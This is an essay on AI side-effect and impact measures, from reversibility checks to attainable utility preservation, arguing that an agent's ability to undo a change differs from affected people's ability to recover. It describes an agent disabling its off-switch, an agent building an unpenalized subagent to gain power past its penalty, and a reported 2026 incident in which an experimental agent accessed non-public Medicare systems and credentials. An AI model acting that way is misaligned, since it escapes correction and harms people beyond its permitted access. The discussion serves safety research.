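# Whether an AI agent can undo a change, and whether the people affected can

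## What a reversibility check measures

A reversibility check is a safety test for AI agents. An action passes if the agent could afterwards return the world to its earlier state. Researchers first built such checks for simulated robots and small puzzle worlds, and more recently for software agents that change bookings and edit files. The checks are appealing because no designer can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone, and mistakes the agent can undo seem to call for less caution.

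Suppose a household robot, sent to clean a hallway, pushes a heavy wardrobe across the door of a storage room. The robot could push it back in under a minute, so the move passes the check. But the eighty-year-old woman who lives there can't move the wardrobe herself. If the robot is away for repair, or doesn't know she wants something from that room, the door stays blocked.

If the acting agent (the AI system whose action is being judged) could reverse what it did, how reliably does that mean the affected people (everyone whose situation the action changes) could reverse or correct it too? If they often cannot, what should a safety test measure instead?

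### States, policies and values

Most reversibility checks come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. In this model, a state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the wardrobe and the robot are and whether the door is clear. An action takes the world from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

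A value function gives the total reward an actor can expect from a given state onwards under a given policy. The optimal value function assumes the actor follows the best policy available to it. A Q-function gives the expected total reward for a given state and first action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.90.

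A value function depends on which actions a particular actor can take and how well that actor chooses among them, so the same state can have very different values for two actors.

The most literal reversibility check uses a value function. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent with two policies, one for doing the task and one for returning to the starting position. The agent takes an action only if its value under the reset policy is above a threshold, $Q_{reset}(s,a) > Q_{min}$. Otherwise it stops the task and returns to the start. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had earlier proposed defining safety as always being able to return, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their method was for robots exploring unknown ground, and Martian terrain was one of their test problems. In both papers, the agent itself makes the return trip.

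### Relative reachability

A check that tests only whether the starting state can be restored is crude. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small test in which a box blocks the agent's route to its goal. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways to a spot from which the agent can still move it. After either route, the agent is on the far side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting arrangement. An agent penalized for losing the starting state therefore gets the same penalty for both routes and takes the shorter one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this a "what the hell effect", meaning that once an agent has done something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, nothing discourages it from doing further damage.

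Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, dealt with this by counting every state instead of one. They begin with reachability, which expresses how surely and how quickly an actor can get from state $s$ to state $x$:

$$R(s;x) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(s;x)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(s;x)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $x$. Reachability is 1 if the world is already in state $x$, 0 if no policy ever gets there, and somewhere in between if the trip is long or uncertain. The penalty then compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, averaging the losses over the whole set of states $\mathcal{S}$:

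$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t;x) - R(s_t;x),\ 0\big)$$

The penalty counts only losses, so gains cannot offset them. The agent receives its task reward minus the penalty times a weight that the designer sets. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state in which the box is elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a much larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. In the experiments, the agent took the longer route instead.

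The measure depends on the acting agent through the term $\max_\pi$, a maximum over the policies that the agent could follow given its strength and its knowledge of the world. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna likewise described the method as comparing "what kind of options the agent has" after acting with those it would have had otherwise.

In the wardrobe example, the loss depends on whose actions the maximum is taken over. If the robot needs ten steps to put everything back, the reachability of the old arrangement falls from 1 to about 0.90, a loss of 0.10 on that state. With no discounting, the loss is zero. If the maximum is taken over the resident's actions instead, the same wardrobe position reduces reachability from 1 to 0, the largest loss the formula allows.

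### The baseline

A baseline is the state that the penalty treats as the normal course of events. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty applies to every departure from it, including changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent has a motive to stop those changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor-belt restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves towards a diner. Under relative reachability with a starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because it could do nothing further with the sushi once the diner had eaten it.

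The inaction baseline removes this motive by comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the belt, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing. With discounting switched on, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, since a broken vase brought the world closer to the baseline.

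In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability combined with this baseline passed all three of their tests, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it. Krakovna has since moved away from it. In her counterexample, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes the new default, so the agent has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase indoors. On AXRP, she described the choice of baseline as an open question and said that none of the current proposals satisfied her.

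The sushi test includes a diner at the end of the belt. The baseline protects the diner's meal by treating it as part of the default course of events, but the penalty has no term for what the diner could do next. The box world contains only the agent, so the question of whose ability to move the box matters never arises. Krakovna did see a danger to people in the starting-state version. She added to the interview that an agent with a motive to interfere might take control of its surroundings to stop humans from closing off options, which would be bad for human autonomy.

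### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues started from a different worry. Designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward function, notice the mistake and correct it, and the correction is useless if the agent has meanwhile broken the equipment it needs. So the agent should preserve its ability to do well at goals other than its present one. This ability is its attainable utility. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, and each action $a$ in state $s$ carries the penalty

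$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward for the action then becomes

$$R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

with $R$ the task reward, λ the designer's caution and Scale a normalising term, by default the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, thirty at a time in the standard setting, and found that as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that goals overlap: an agent that wedges a crate into a corner harms its prospects on a great many of them at once. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one auxiliary goal for each state.

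Every $Q_{R_i}$ in the formula measures how much of goal $i$ the acting agent could attain by its own best actions. This would still be true if someone added one of the resident's goals to the list. The robot would score its own ability to get things out of the storage room, which is excellent.

The paper comes close to considering whether people can undo a change when it explains why the penalty uses absolute differences, which penalize gains in the agent's abilities as much as losses: "we also must remain able to implement the correction." An agent about to be shut down could preserve its attainable utility by hiding or disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But the formula measures people's loss of control only indirectly, as a jump in what the agent can attain, and the jump can be easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has two steps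 in which to disable its off-switch. Compared with waiting one step, disabling it immediately changes the auxiliary value by just 1, since the agent could still disable it on the next step. Compared with being off, the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the paper's setting of 0.996. The simplest version of the agent, which looks one step ahead, failed this test. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the results.

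### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a measure of this kind from a reason why side effects matter in the first place. (A side effect is a change that the agent causes and its task did not ask for.) Their answer is that "we may want the agent to perform other tasks" later in the same surroundings. A broken vase matters because someone may later ask for flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward in state $s$:

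$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state $i$, and the paper treats all goal states as equally likely. $D(s)$ is the probability that the current task ends in state $s$, β sets how much the future counts relative to the present, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the optimal policy needs to get from $s$ to $i$. The plain reversibility check is the case with only one possible future task, restoring the starting state.

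On its own, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because eating the sushi rules out future tasks that involve it. The 2020 paper therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets the reward only when both agents have reached the future task's goal, so it gains nothing from doing better than the reference agent. In a deterministic environment, this modified reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

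In the experiments, the future-task reward clearly worked better than a simple reversibility reward. An agent with the reversibility reward caused one side effect per episode in the box world and two in a puzzle with two boxes, the same as an agent with no safety term. The exact version of the future-task reward reduced both figures to zero. The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, but an agent using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for the reversibility agent.

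The agent enters this formula through $V_i^*$, the optimal value function for the agent carrying out task $i$. The justification also depends on the agent, because its abilities are the right ones to preserve if every future task goes to that same agent. But people do most things in their own homes and offices themselves, and the woman in the hallway may want to fetch her own suitcase.

### Learning what can be undone from experience

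All these formulas require the agent to know, or to learn, how to get from one state to many others. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, looked for something cheaper. They define the degree of reversibility of an action as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning at some point to the state in which the agent took it:

$$\phi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\ p_\pi\big(\text{the agent returns to } s \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big)$$

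Instead of computing this, their agent learns to guess the order of events. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, but a robot moves from the left of the table to the right as often as it moves from right to left.

1. The agent acts, and the system records the sequence of observations.
2. A program picks pairs of observations from the same stretch of the record and shuffles each pair.
3. A neural network learns to predict which of the two came first.
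4. If the network is very confident about the order of "before" and "after" for some action, the system treats the action as irreversible.
5. The agent either loses some reward for such an action (the version for exploration) or has to draw a different action from its policy (the version for control).

The method worked well in simulation. In a world where walking on grass ruins it, the control version learned to reach its goal and ruined no grass at any point in training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a warehouse, an agent with the exploration version learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. In one of the paper's examples, a push counts as reversible even though undoing it takes at least seventeen moves.

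This method defines reversibility using the best of the acting agent's policies, and estimates it from the agent's own recorded behaviour. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that an agent which always visits one place before another may conclude that no other order is possible, so they rely on policies that keep changing and stay partly random. They also prove that the learned score is at least half the true probability of return under the agent's current policy. A score near zero therefore shows that the agent will rarely return under that policy. A high score doesn't guarantee that even the agent can return, yet the check allows an action when its score is high.

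### Later versions

The idea took its present form in these papers from 2018 to 2021, and later work has mostly reduced the computation it needs or made it stricter or more practical. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaced the neural network with a running count of how often the agent returns to where it was within a fixed number of steps. It also added a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly. In a standard gridworld with a cliff, this cut falls by more than 99.8 percent.

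Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure how much it costs to reverse an action. In their shopping-agent example, putting an item in the cart costs at most one unit to reverse. Reversing an order that has already shipped costs at least twelve units, ten of them for the return. The worst-case cost has no upper limit because the item may keep selling out while the agent tries to get it back into the cart. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a human before it takes an action whose reversal cost has no acceptable upper limit.

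For language-model agents that operate other software, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks a call when it finds no sequence of calls that would reverse that call, or only one that scores below 0.80. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts software tools into classes by what the "acting principal" can restore. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a change reversible when the software running the agent can restore the object "without external coordination". In all three, reversibility still depends on what the actor that made the change can undo, although that actor is now a program with a set of permissions rather than a policy in a grid.

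### Agent reversibility and human recoverability

Agent reversibility is the extent to which the agent that took an action could restore the earlier state by its own actions. Human recoverability is the extent to which the people affected could correct or undo the outcome with the knowledge, time, skill and access they have.

Taking the maximum over the affected people's policies instead of the agent's would not be enough to measure whether those people can undo the change. The maximum assumes that the actor finds the best available policy, and people often do not. The best policy for the woman with the blocked door might be to ring a neighbour who owns a furniture trolley, but she cannot follow it if she has never heard of the trolley. Her target is also different, because she needs to get into the storage room, and a second key to its garden door would do as well as returning the wardrobe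 to its old position.

An agent's ability to undo a change doesn't imply that the people affected can undo it, or the reverse. A software agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account may be unable to recall it, while the account holder can call the bank. The robot can also help the woman undo the change if it is running, she knows she can ask, and it does what she says.

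## How a change can be reversible for the agent but not for people

A change may be reversible for the acting agent and the affected people alike, for only one of them, or for neither.

Suppose an office agent moves a meeting to Thursday on a shared calendar. The agent can move it back, and so can anyone invited. If the agent instead emails a confidential reference to the wrong company, neither the agent nor the office can make the recipient forget it. A reversibility check correctly allows the calendar change and blocks the email.

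Only the agent can undo putting the wardrobe in front of the storage-room door, yet the check allows it, which is too lax. The check is too strict when an agent has permission to do something but not to undo it. For example, an agent might be able to submit a leave request but not withdraw it. The check blocks the request even though the employee can withdraw it with one click.

Excessive strictness usually does less harm, but someone has to do the blocked job by hand or approve it, and a person who receives many needless requests for approval has a reason to lower the pass mark. Lowering it wouldn't help with the leave request unless it were lowered to zero, because the agent has no chance of withdrawing that request, and a pass mark of zero would let every change through.

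The two mismatches depend on what prevents the change from being undone. Neither the robot nor its owner can restore a broken vase, so the robot's loss of options is a good guide to the owner's. But a heavy weight, a missing password or a lack of training may stop only one of them. Tests in the box world, where the agent is alone, can't reveal either mismatch. When the host of AXRP (2021) asked Krakovna how her research might do harm, she named "a false sense of security". If an impact measure seemed to work, its designers might leave out other safeguards that would have been more useful.

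### A clinic's records

Whether a change counts as reversible depends on the agent's skill. In an invented example, a small clinic has an agent move its patient records to a new system. The staff then find that they have to go through two extra screens to see a patient's drug allergies, and they want the old system back.

Suppose the check scores the move by discounted reachability, with a discount of 0.9 per day, so a return that takes $N$ days scores $0.9^N$. The move passes if it scores at least 0.5, so the agent can take at most six days to restore the old system. Eysenbach and colleagues used the same kind of threshold in *Leave no Trace*.

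An agent that needs 10 days to convert the records back scores 0.35, so the check blocks the move. The supplier then releases a version that needs one day and scores 0.90, and the check approves the same move. The staff, working alone, would need 40 days to retype and verify everything, so their score is 0.015 with either version.

The table adds a variant in which the clinic has kept a good backup that the staff can restore themselves in two days.

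| | Staff need 2 days (score 0.81) | Staff need 40 days (score 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent needs 1 day (score 0.90) | Approved, and both can undo the move | Approved, though only the agent can undo it |
| Agent needs 10 days (score 0.35) | Blocked, though the staff can undo it | Blocked, and neither can undo it in time |

The upgrade moves the clinic from the bottom row to the top. This corrects an overly strict verdict if the clinic has a backup, but replaces a correct verdict with an overly lax one if it doesn't. For any fixed set of changes and fixed group of people, as the agent gets better at undoing changes, the check blocks fewer that people could have undone and approves more that they could not.

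Raising the pass mark would be a poor remedy. The mark would have to be above 0.90 to block the better agent's move. The check would then also block every other change that takes the agent a day to reverse, including those the staff could reverse in an hour.

A penalty has the same weakness as a pass mark. Suppose the only goal is to have the old system in place, and the agent scores 1 on it without the move. The move lowers that score by 0.65 for the slower agent and by 0.10 for the better one, so the penalty shrinks to less than a sixth while the staff's loss stays at 0.985. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, but this doesn't help here because the upgrade came before the decision. The better agent has its new skill whether it moves the records or does nothing, so comparing the two doesn't count the skill as a gain.

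Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation for measuring what an action rules out from the agent's point of view rather than what people can do.

### Recovery with and without the agent's help

The staff don't have to work alone. If they can ask the better agent to convert the records back and it does so, they have the old system again after a day. In that case, a measure that ignored the agent's skill would underestimate how easily people can undo the change.

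But the agent's score of 0.90 describes what it could do if it tried to restore the old system, not what it will do. Once the move is finished, the agent may have no reason to restore the records. Krakovna made the same distinction on AXRP when she explained her future-task method, in which designers imagine the agent carrying out a later task but never assign it. As with the open front door, the stepwise inaction baseline can even discourage a reversal, because converting the records back counts as another change and incurs its own penalty.

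Suppose the agent's help is available 80 percent of the time, and the staff learn at once whether they will get it. Their score is then

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.015 \approx 0.72.$$

With the slower agent it would be about 0.28. So the upgrade improves the staff's prospects if they can call on the agent. Help would have to be available about 55 percent of the time for their score to reach the pass mark.

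The figure of 0.72 is an average over two very different outcomes. The staff wait one day four times in five and 40 days one time in five, for an average wait of 8.8 days. A certain wait of 8.8 days would score only 0.40, and the move would fail. The scores differ because, under discounting, each further day of delay lowers the score by less than the day before, so extending a wait that already scores near zero barely changes the average. A clinic that could manage without its old records for a week but not a month would want to know the chance of the long wait as well as the average.

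The 80 percent may also be the wrong number to use. Staff will most want to reverse the move when something has gone wrong with it, which is also when they are most likely to have stopped trusting the agent or switched it off. If help is available in only 20 percent of those cases, the staff's score for those cases is about 0.19, even though the agent works well in most weeks.

Three estimates of human recoverability are therefore useful:

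- **Recovery by people alone** assumes that the agent is idle but its accounts and tools still work. In the example, this gives 0.015.
- **Recovery with the agent's help** depends on how often people can get that help, and gives 0.72 at 80 percent.
- **Recovery without the agent** covers the cases in which someone has switched it off or replaced it, or it will not cooperate.

People can find it harder to reverse a change after the agent is removed than when it is present but not helping. If the only key for exporting records from the new system belongs to the agent's account, closing that account blocks even the staff's slow route, and their score falls from 0.015 to zero. A replacement agent may score higher than this but lower than the original. If it needs 10 days, the score is 0.35, still below the pass mark. An agent that is running but takes its instructions from the supplier may be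 no more useful to the clinic than one that is switched off.

### The case for measuring the agent

The researchers who built agent-centred measures knew they were leaving people's abilities out. In Turner's interview on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it. He asked whether Turner had measured the robot's abilities instead because they were easier to specify, and Turner said this was a big part of the reason. A designer knows which actions a robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to list or quantify, and Turner didn't know how to solve the problems this raises.

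Besides retyping the records, the clinic's staff might phone the old supplier, find a forgotten backup disk or pay a contractor. Estimating the probability that they would recover the records is hard, because a designer has to predict which of these options they would think of and how well they would carry it out. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, a measure of human power, needs a model of how people behave given each goal they might have. An agent-centred measure doesn't require predicting what people would do.

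Attainable utility preservation can also work with very little information. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects while preserving its ability to achieve only one auxiliary goal. Turner explained on AXRP that a neural network had produced this goal by compressing the agent's observations into a single number. He added that the penalized agent sometimes did better at the original task than an agent trained on that task alone.

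Turner said on AXRP that preserving the agent's abilities helps other people by limiting how much they can lose. If people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they want, they can always tell it to do that. In the clinic, the staff would ask for the old system and have it back the next day, for a loss of 0.10.

Turner said this argument holds only if people can still correct the agent and the agent's score fairly measures what the outcome is worth to them. He noted that the second condition doesn't always hold, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner can. Filan suggested, and Turner agreed, that the argument also assumes people mostly get things done through the agent, so it works better the more readily the agent accepts correction. In the clinic, the 80 percent figure represents these conditions, and the staff's loss is limited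 only while they can get the agent to help.

#### Does the measure really need no model of people?

In *Reversible changes* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions whether any measure of reversibility can ignore what people care about. He imagines a robot that could take a short cut through a shallow pool by kicking a bucket of water into it. If people care only about having roughly that much water, anyone can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. If the water has a particular balance of salts for an industrial process, undoing it is difficult. If it is the last bath water of someone's dead husband, nobody can undo it. The physical event is the same in each case, and whether the earlier state has been restored depends only on what people care about.

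Turner replied that attainable utility preservation isn't about literal reversibility, and that a reasonably far-sighted agent would walk around the bucket because kicking it would change the agent's ability to achieve most goals. Armstrong answered that a robot must sometimes kick the bucket, because almost every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

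In the same discussion, Krakovna proposed that designers could lower the weight of the whole penalty for an urgent task, such as putting out a fire across the pool, and could give more weight to the states or goals that people care about. She thought an agent might infer some of what people care about from how they have arranged their surroundings. Later, on AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about human values, but she hoped it would need less information about people than a full account of what they want.

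The clinic's score of 0.90 depends on a judgment of this kind. Suppose the agent can restore every test result in a day but not the informal notes that nurses typed into an unused address field. Whether it has restored the records depends on whether the nurses relied on those notes. So an agent-centred measure doesn't require modelling what people can do, but someone still has to decide which differences matter to those people.

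#### Keeping the agent from gaining power

Turner's other defence concerns power, which he defines as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. On AXRP, he asked why giving an AI a slightly wrong goal should lead to disaster rather than a slightly bad result. A large part of his answer was that an agent can achieve almost any goal better by gaining control, which it may take from people. A penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities removes much of this motive. If the agent has nothing to gain by taking power, people keep what they have, even though the penalty contains no description of people.

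The defence works for some versions of the clinic example. Suppose the agent would also make itself the system's only administrator while moving the records. It could then do many things it couldn't do before, so the penalty for gaining ability would be large, and a sufficiently cautious agent would leave the staff's accounts alone.

In the original version, however, the agent gains almost nothing. The staff lose their ability to get the old system back, but that ability doesn't pass to the agent, which could already do the conversion. The penalty on this goal is 0.10, as before. Turner's argument covers only losses that people suffer because the agent gains power, which excludes the wardrobe and the clinic's records, where nobody gains from the loss.

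For a robot in an ordinary building, Turner wanted a measure that stops it from breaking things. For a very capable AI, he thought the greatest loss would come from the AI taking power, and that a measure should deal with this before broken vases. The argument about power applies only to measures that penalize gains. Relative reachability doesn't do this in its standard form, although Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer could add such a penalty.

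### A second agent outside the measure

Armstrong found a way for an agent to avoid the penalty even when it gains power. The measure covers only what that particular agent could do, so the agent can build another agent to act in its place.

His example is a small grid with two buttons. A robot earns its reward when any robot reaches the blue button. To limit the first robot's power, the designer also penalizes it whenever it could reach the red button faster than from its starting place, which is eight steps away. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a 28-step detour to avoid a penalty. But it can assemble a second robot from parts nearby, and the second robot can take the direct route in nine steps. The first robot stays eight steps from the red button, so the penalty remains zero. This earns the reward sooner than the detour as long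 as building the second robot takes fewer than 19 steps and incurs no penalty itself.

The trick depends on the first robot giving up control of its helper. If it could order the helper to press the red button, it could get the button pressed much sooner, and the penalty would rise. An agent under this penalty therefore does better with a helper that won't take its orders, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

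The stepwise inaction baseline makes the problem worse. Once the second agent is running, the first can do nothing. The penalty is then zero whatever the second agent does, because it compares doing nothing with doing nothing. The first agent still has to avoid a penalty while building the second. Armstrong's solution is to program the second agent so that, if the first pursued one of the auxiliary goals, the second would help or hinder it just enough to keep the first agent's score unchanged.

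*Subagents and impact measures* concludes that building a second agent lets the first become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. With the inaction baseline, this mostly defeats attainable utility preservation as a limit on power. Relative reachability is not defeated, because it requires the agent to keep enough ability to reach many states, and building a second agent does not let it avoid that requirement.

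The penalty still preserves the agent's ability to restore the old records, but the staff may be unable to make use of that ability. The limit on gaining power fails, and Turner's argument needs that limit to protect people. In the clinic, an agent that would incur a large penalty for making itself the administrator could instead write a separate program that has administrator rights and does not have to obey the agent, which would still lock the staff out.

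On AXRP, Turner discussed penalizing an agent for large increases in its ability to achieve its main goal, instead of using auxiliary goals. This targets the agent's reason for seeking power. He thought such a measure might make sense, but leaned toward thinking there is no clean way to do it while the agent is still designed to maximize a score. It also wouldn't help with the original clinic example, because making the old system harder for the staff to recover doesn't make the agent better at moving records.

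Adding the second agent's abilities to the measure would require a way to recognize such an agent. Armstrong sees this as difficult because the helper needn't be intelligent. A boulder set rolling in the right direction could do the same job, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose a different goal.

A measure of what the staff can do doesn't require anyone to draw that line. Their score for recovering the old system falls to 0.015 whether the agent moved the records itself or built a helper to do it. With a stepwise baseline, though, the designer would still have to count the staff's predicted loss at the step when the agent builds the helper, because once the helper is running, the first agent's inaction again carries no penalty.

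## What people need to undo a change: notice, time and skill

The clinic's staff scored 0.015 for recovering their old records system because retyping everything would take them 40 days. That score is correct only if they learn of the problem at once, can start before the damage is permanent and still know how to keep records without the agent. Otherwise their real score is lower, even if they have all the access rights and saved copies they need, while the agent's score stays at 0.90.

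### Notice

People who don't know about a change can't decide to undo it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) covers the wider problem of side effects on what others know or believe. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the rest of the household still expects cake after dinner, but that belief is now false.

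An AI can create false beliefs by giving out misinformation, by doing something that onlookers misread, or by changing the world without telling anyone. It can cause ignorance by moving things to places people don't know about. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, and he goes there and catches the disease.

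Suppose a household robot moves an old woman's spare key from a drawer to a kitchen tin. The robot could return the key in seconds, so the move passes a reversibility check. She is physically able to return it too, but she doesn't know the robot moved it, so she will search the drawer and conclude that she has lost the key.

#### A reward that depends on what people have seen

Klassen and colleagues adapted one of their earlier methods, which rewards a robot for leaving people well placed to do their own tasks. In the new version, the robot sees everything and acts first, then a person who sees only part of the world acts.

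An ordinary value function depends only on the state of the world. That isn't enough here, because two people in the same kitchen will act differently if only one of them saw where the plates went. The paper therefore uses a value function $V(h,s)$ with two inputs. The person's observations $h$ determine what the person will do, and the true state $s$ determines what happens as a result. The robot's reward at each step is

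$$r'_t = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_t & \text{while the robot is still working} \\ \alpha_1 r_t + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\big[V(h, s_{t+1})\big] & \text{on its last step} \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for its own task and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of the robot's interests and the person's. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, so it averages over a probability distribution $P$ of value functions the person might have. As written, the formula also pays the robot for making the person better off than before. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can cap the last term at its value in the starting state.

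Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal and leaves. The person then comes in, but doesn't know what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. Both lose one point for each action they take. The table shows how many points the person lost because of the robot's behaviour.

| Situation | Robot with no safety term | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person has seen |
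|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants the dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wants the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person wants the dishes and will check only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet and a sign warns of it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The dishes start in the right-hand cupboard and the utensils in the corner one. The robot with no safety term leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the person sees everything leaves it all in the right-hand cupboard, which would be closer for someone who knew it was there. Only the third robot puts each item back where the person expects it, which loses it four points. It also walks around the warning sign, which the others knock over, and closes the cupboard so the person doesn't find and eat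 the expired food.

The person who checks only one cupboard can't finish the task, although the dishes are intact and a few steps away. The third robot had wrongly assumed that this person would check both cupboards, but its caution worked anyway because everything was back in its original place.

That caution depends on how the points are weighted. In the experiments, the person's points count about four times as much as the robot's. When everything stays in the corner cupboard, the person loses seven points if they want the dishes and none if they want the utensils, an average of 3.5. With equal weights, putting both items back would not be worthwhile, because the robot would lose four points to spare the person an average loss of 3.5.

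Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and they call learning such policies an important challenge. The formula penalizes the robot for causing a false belief only if the person then does worse at a task the robot has considered. If undoing the robot's change is not among those tasks, the robot gains nothing from making the change easy to notice.

#### Telling people what has changed

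An agent can also tell people what it has done. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) say an agent should ask permission before taking steps that are costly, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences. While it works, the user needs to be able to follow its progress and step in. Afterwards, the agent should report side effects, such as having signed the user up for a credit card to get a cheaper flight.

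But reporting everything can hide what matters. In another of their examples, an agent that manages someone's social media accounts sends updates about every draft and schedule change. It mentions in one of dozens of updates that it has moved a post to the same time as a sensitive industry event. The user misses that update, and the post causes a backlash.

Bansal and colleagues suggest summaries that focus on significant changes, particularly irreversible ones. This works badly if the agent judges irreversibility by its own abilities. The blocked storage room and the clinic's new records system would then count as reversible and could drop out of the summary, even though people would struggle to undo them. The advice also concerns the agent's users, and the people affected may not be users.

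#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating, and it lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of Medicare's statistics service. It retrieved internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

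Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages released to parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

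In its first notice, sent by email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But Gibson reports that in its statement of 28 September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency can replace a stolen password only if it knows which one was stolen.

A reversibility check limited to the server would have blocked little of this, because reading a file doesn't change the server, and an agent that can write a file can often delete it.

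The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks, but not for identifying and responding to an incident like this one. The review considers the immediate effects on cyber security less important than what the case revealed about Australia's preparedness. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly.

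### Time

Many changes can be corrected only for a while. People succeed if

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{repair}} \le T_{\text{window}}$$

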